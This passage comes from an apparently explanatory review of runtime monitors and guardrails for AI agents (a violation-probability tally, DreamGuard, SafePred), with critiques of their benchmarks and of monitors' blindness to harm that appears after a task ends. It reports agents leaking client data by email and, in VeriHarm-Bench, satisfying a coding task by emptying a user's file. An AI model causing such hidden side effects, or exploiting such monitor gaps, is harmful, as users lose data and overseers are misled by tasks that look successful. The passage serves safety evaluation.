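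They ran Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated tasks and measured how often it moved from one level to another. They used these rates to calculate the chance of a violation within any given number of steps. In communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% at every level.

Their monitor interrupts the agent when the calculated chance passes a threshold. In tests it caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps early, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of safe runs. But the type of task alone predicts violations about as well. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, compared with 6 of the 157 technical runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run before the agent did anything would have caught 180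 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%).

The labels partly explain this pattern. They are based on which tool the agent used, so an email counts as a leak even if the agent removed every personal detail. An agent that has to read client records and then write to someone can hardly avoid a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this labeling may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks.

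The tally would also work badly for an agent that runs for months, because the recorded levels of data and tools never fall the way insulin on board does as the insulin acts. If the agent read one confidential file in January, an unrelated email in June would still count as a leak. In the model, every agent eventually commits a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori point out that real agents finish their tasks and stop, so they calculate the risk over a limited number of steps.

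### DreamGuard

DreamGuard learns its running tally instead of using fixed rules. A language model converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small network combines these with an internal state carried over from earlier steps and predicts the state after the action. DreamGuard uses that prediction to calculate two scores, one for immediate hazard and one for risk that is building up. It blocks the action if the immediate hazard is high, and pauses the agent if the combined evidence from both scores, including the build-up over recent steps, is high. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

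The network predicts only one step ahead, but it is trained to recognise danger slightly earlier. The target for the build-up score is 1 at the first hazardous action and one step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and zero at every earlier step.

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. SafePred flagged a larger share of the safe runs (44.4%) than of the unsafe ones (37.0%). These percentages are consistent with a test of only 27 runs of each kind, which would mean DreamGuard missed one unsafe run and wrongly flagged one safe run.

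The comparison favours DreamGuard because Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated it on other runs from SafetyDrift. The benchmark repeats each task about nine times, so most of the test tasks had probably appeared in those runs. DreamGuard also takes the task instruction as input, so it may have learned which tasks tend to end in a violation. Its warnings came 3.6 steps before the first hazardous action on average, which fits this explanation because its training targets reach back only three steps.

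In one example from the paper, DreamGuard gave no early warning. An agent was updating a vulnerable software package, and DreamGuard allowed its first seven actions. It paused the eighth, which was the first that the benchmark labels as hazardous. That action was a request to the public index of Python packages, which does not look much like a leak.

DreamGuard flagged 77.2% of unsafe runs on ASSE-Security, a benchmark it had not trained on, with 9.8% false alarms. It stepped in before the first hazardous action in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. That figure understates the protection, because most hazards in this benchmark are immediate and a guardrail can still prevent harm by stopping the hazardous action itself. But the 77.2% includes any warnings that came after that action, so the share of unsafe runs that DreamGuard stopped in time must lie between the two figures.

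Lin and colleagues also ran DreamGuard alongside a working agent on 100 cases from the same benchmark. Without a guardrail, the agent handled 19% of unsafe cases safely and completed 94% of harmless tasks. With DreamGuard, it handled 73% of unsafe cases safely and completed 90% of harmless tasks. With SafePred, the figures were 42% and 67%.

### Steps that are not units of time

For the braking car, 25 steps of 0.1 seconds always cover 2.5 seconds. A step in a computer task is an action, which may take a second or an hour, so the forecasts Zhao and colleagues test, which look up to six actions ahead, cover no fixed length of time. Five steps in SafetyDrift could take ten seconds or an afternoon.

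Counting actions works well when the harm requires another action by the agent. The confidential file stays private until the agent creates the public link, however much time passes. If the link is four actions away, a guardrail that looks four actions ahead can predict the leak, and one that keeps a record of the file can still prevent it just before the agent creates the link.

The Python upgrade can cause harm without further action by the agent. Suppose the agent finishes its task eight steps after the upgrade and someone restarts the machine three weeks later. A rollout of the agent's remaining actions ends after eight steps, so extending its limit to 100 would add nothing. A per-step discount can't give the failure a sensible weight either. The forecast would have to continue until an event, such as the next restart or another program needing the old version. H*, the longest delay before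 a certain harm, has no useful value here, because the restart may come tomorrow or next year.

The agent also stops replanning when the task ends. Right after the upgrade, the machine may still be recoverable, because someone could restore the old version before the restart. But the agent is no longer observing it, and the user thinks the work is done. By contrast, a car's planner or an insulin pump is still running as harm approaches, even if it is too late to prevent the harm.

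An agent that looks ahead only as far as its goal can also miss mistakes that surface after the task ends. The Imagine-then-Plan agents adjust how far they look ahead based on their progress on the task, so they have little reason to imagine what happens afterwards. Vanguard learns to summarise the rest of a run, but the run also ends with the task. SafePred's verbal forecasts can mention a failure weeks later, but its tests don't show whether such forecasts are right.

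Harm that outlasts the task is easy to miss because the task looks successful. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to complete 150 coding tasks and checked separately for a particular harmful side effect. Frontier agents such as GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without the side effect. In one task, the user wanted a script that adds one file to another and can run again without adding the same text twice. The agent met the second requirement by emptying the file it had copied from. The script worked, and the user might not notice the loss until they needed that file.

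Chen, Wei and colleagues selected tasks on which weaker agents had already caused the harm, so the 37% is not an estimate for ordinary work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports a similar problem on realistic long tasks, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 often failed to monitor their side effects.

Before upgrading Python, the agent could check which programs depend on the system's copy, so that it wouldn't need the long forecast. It could also install the new version in a virtual environment, a separate setup for one project that leaves the system's copy alone. A backup would make recovery easier, but only if someone noticed the failure and traced it to the upgrade. The agent has no similar way to undo an email it has already sent.

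Engineers could test for delayed harm by leaving the test machine running after the agent finishes, then restarting it and repeating earlier tasks. VeriHarm-Bench checks the machine's state at the end of the run, so it can detect an emptied file but would miss a service that fails only at the next restart. For the driver update, running the graphics program again would be enough.
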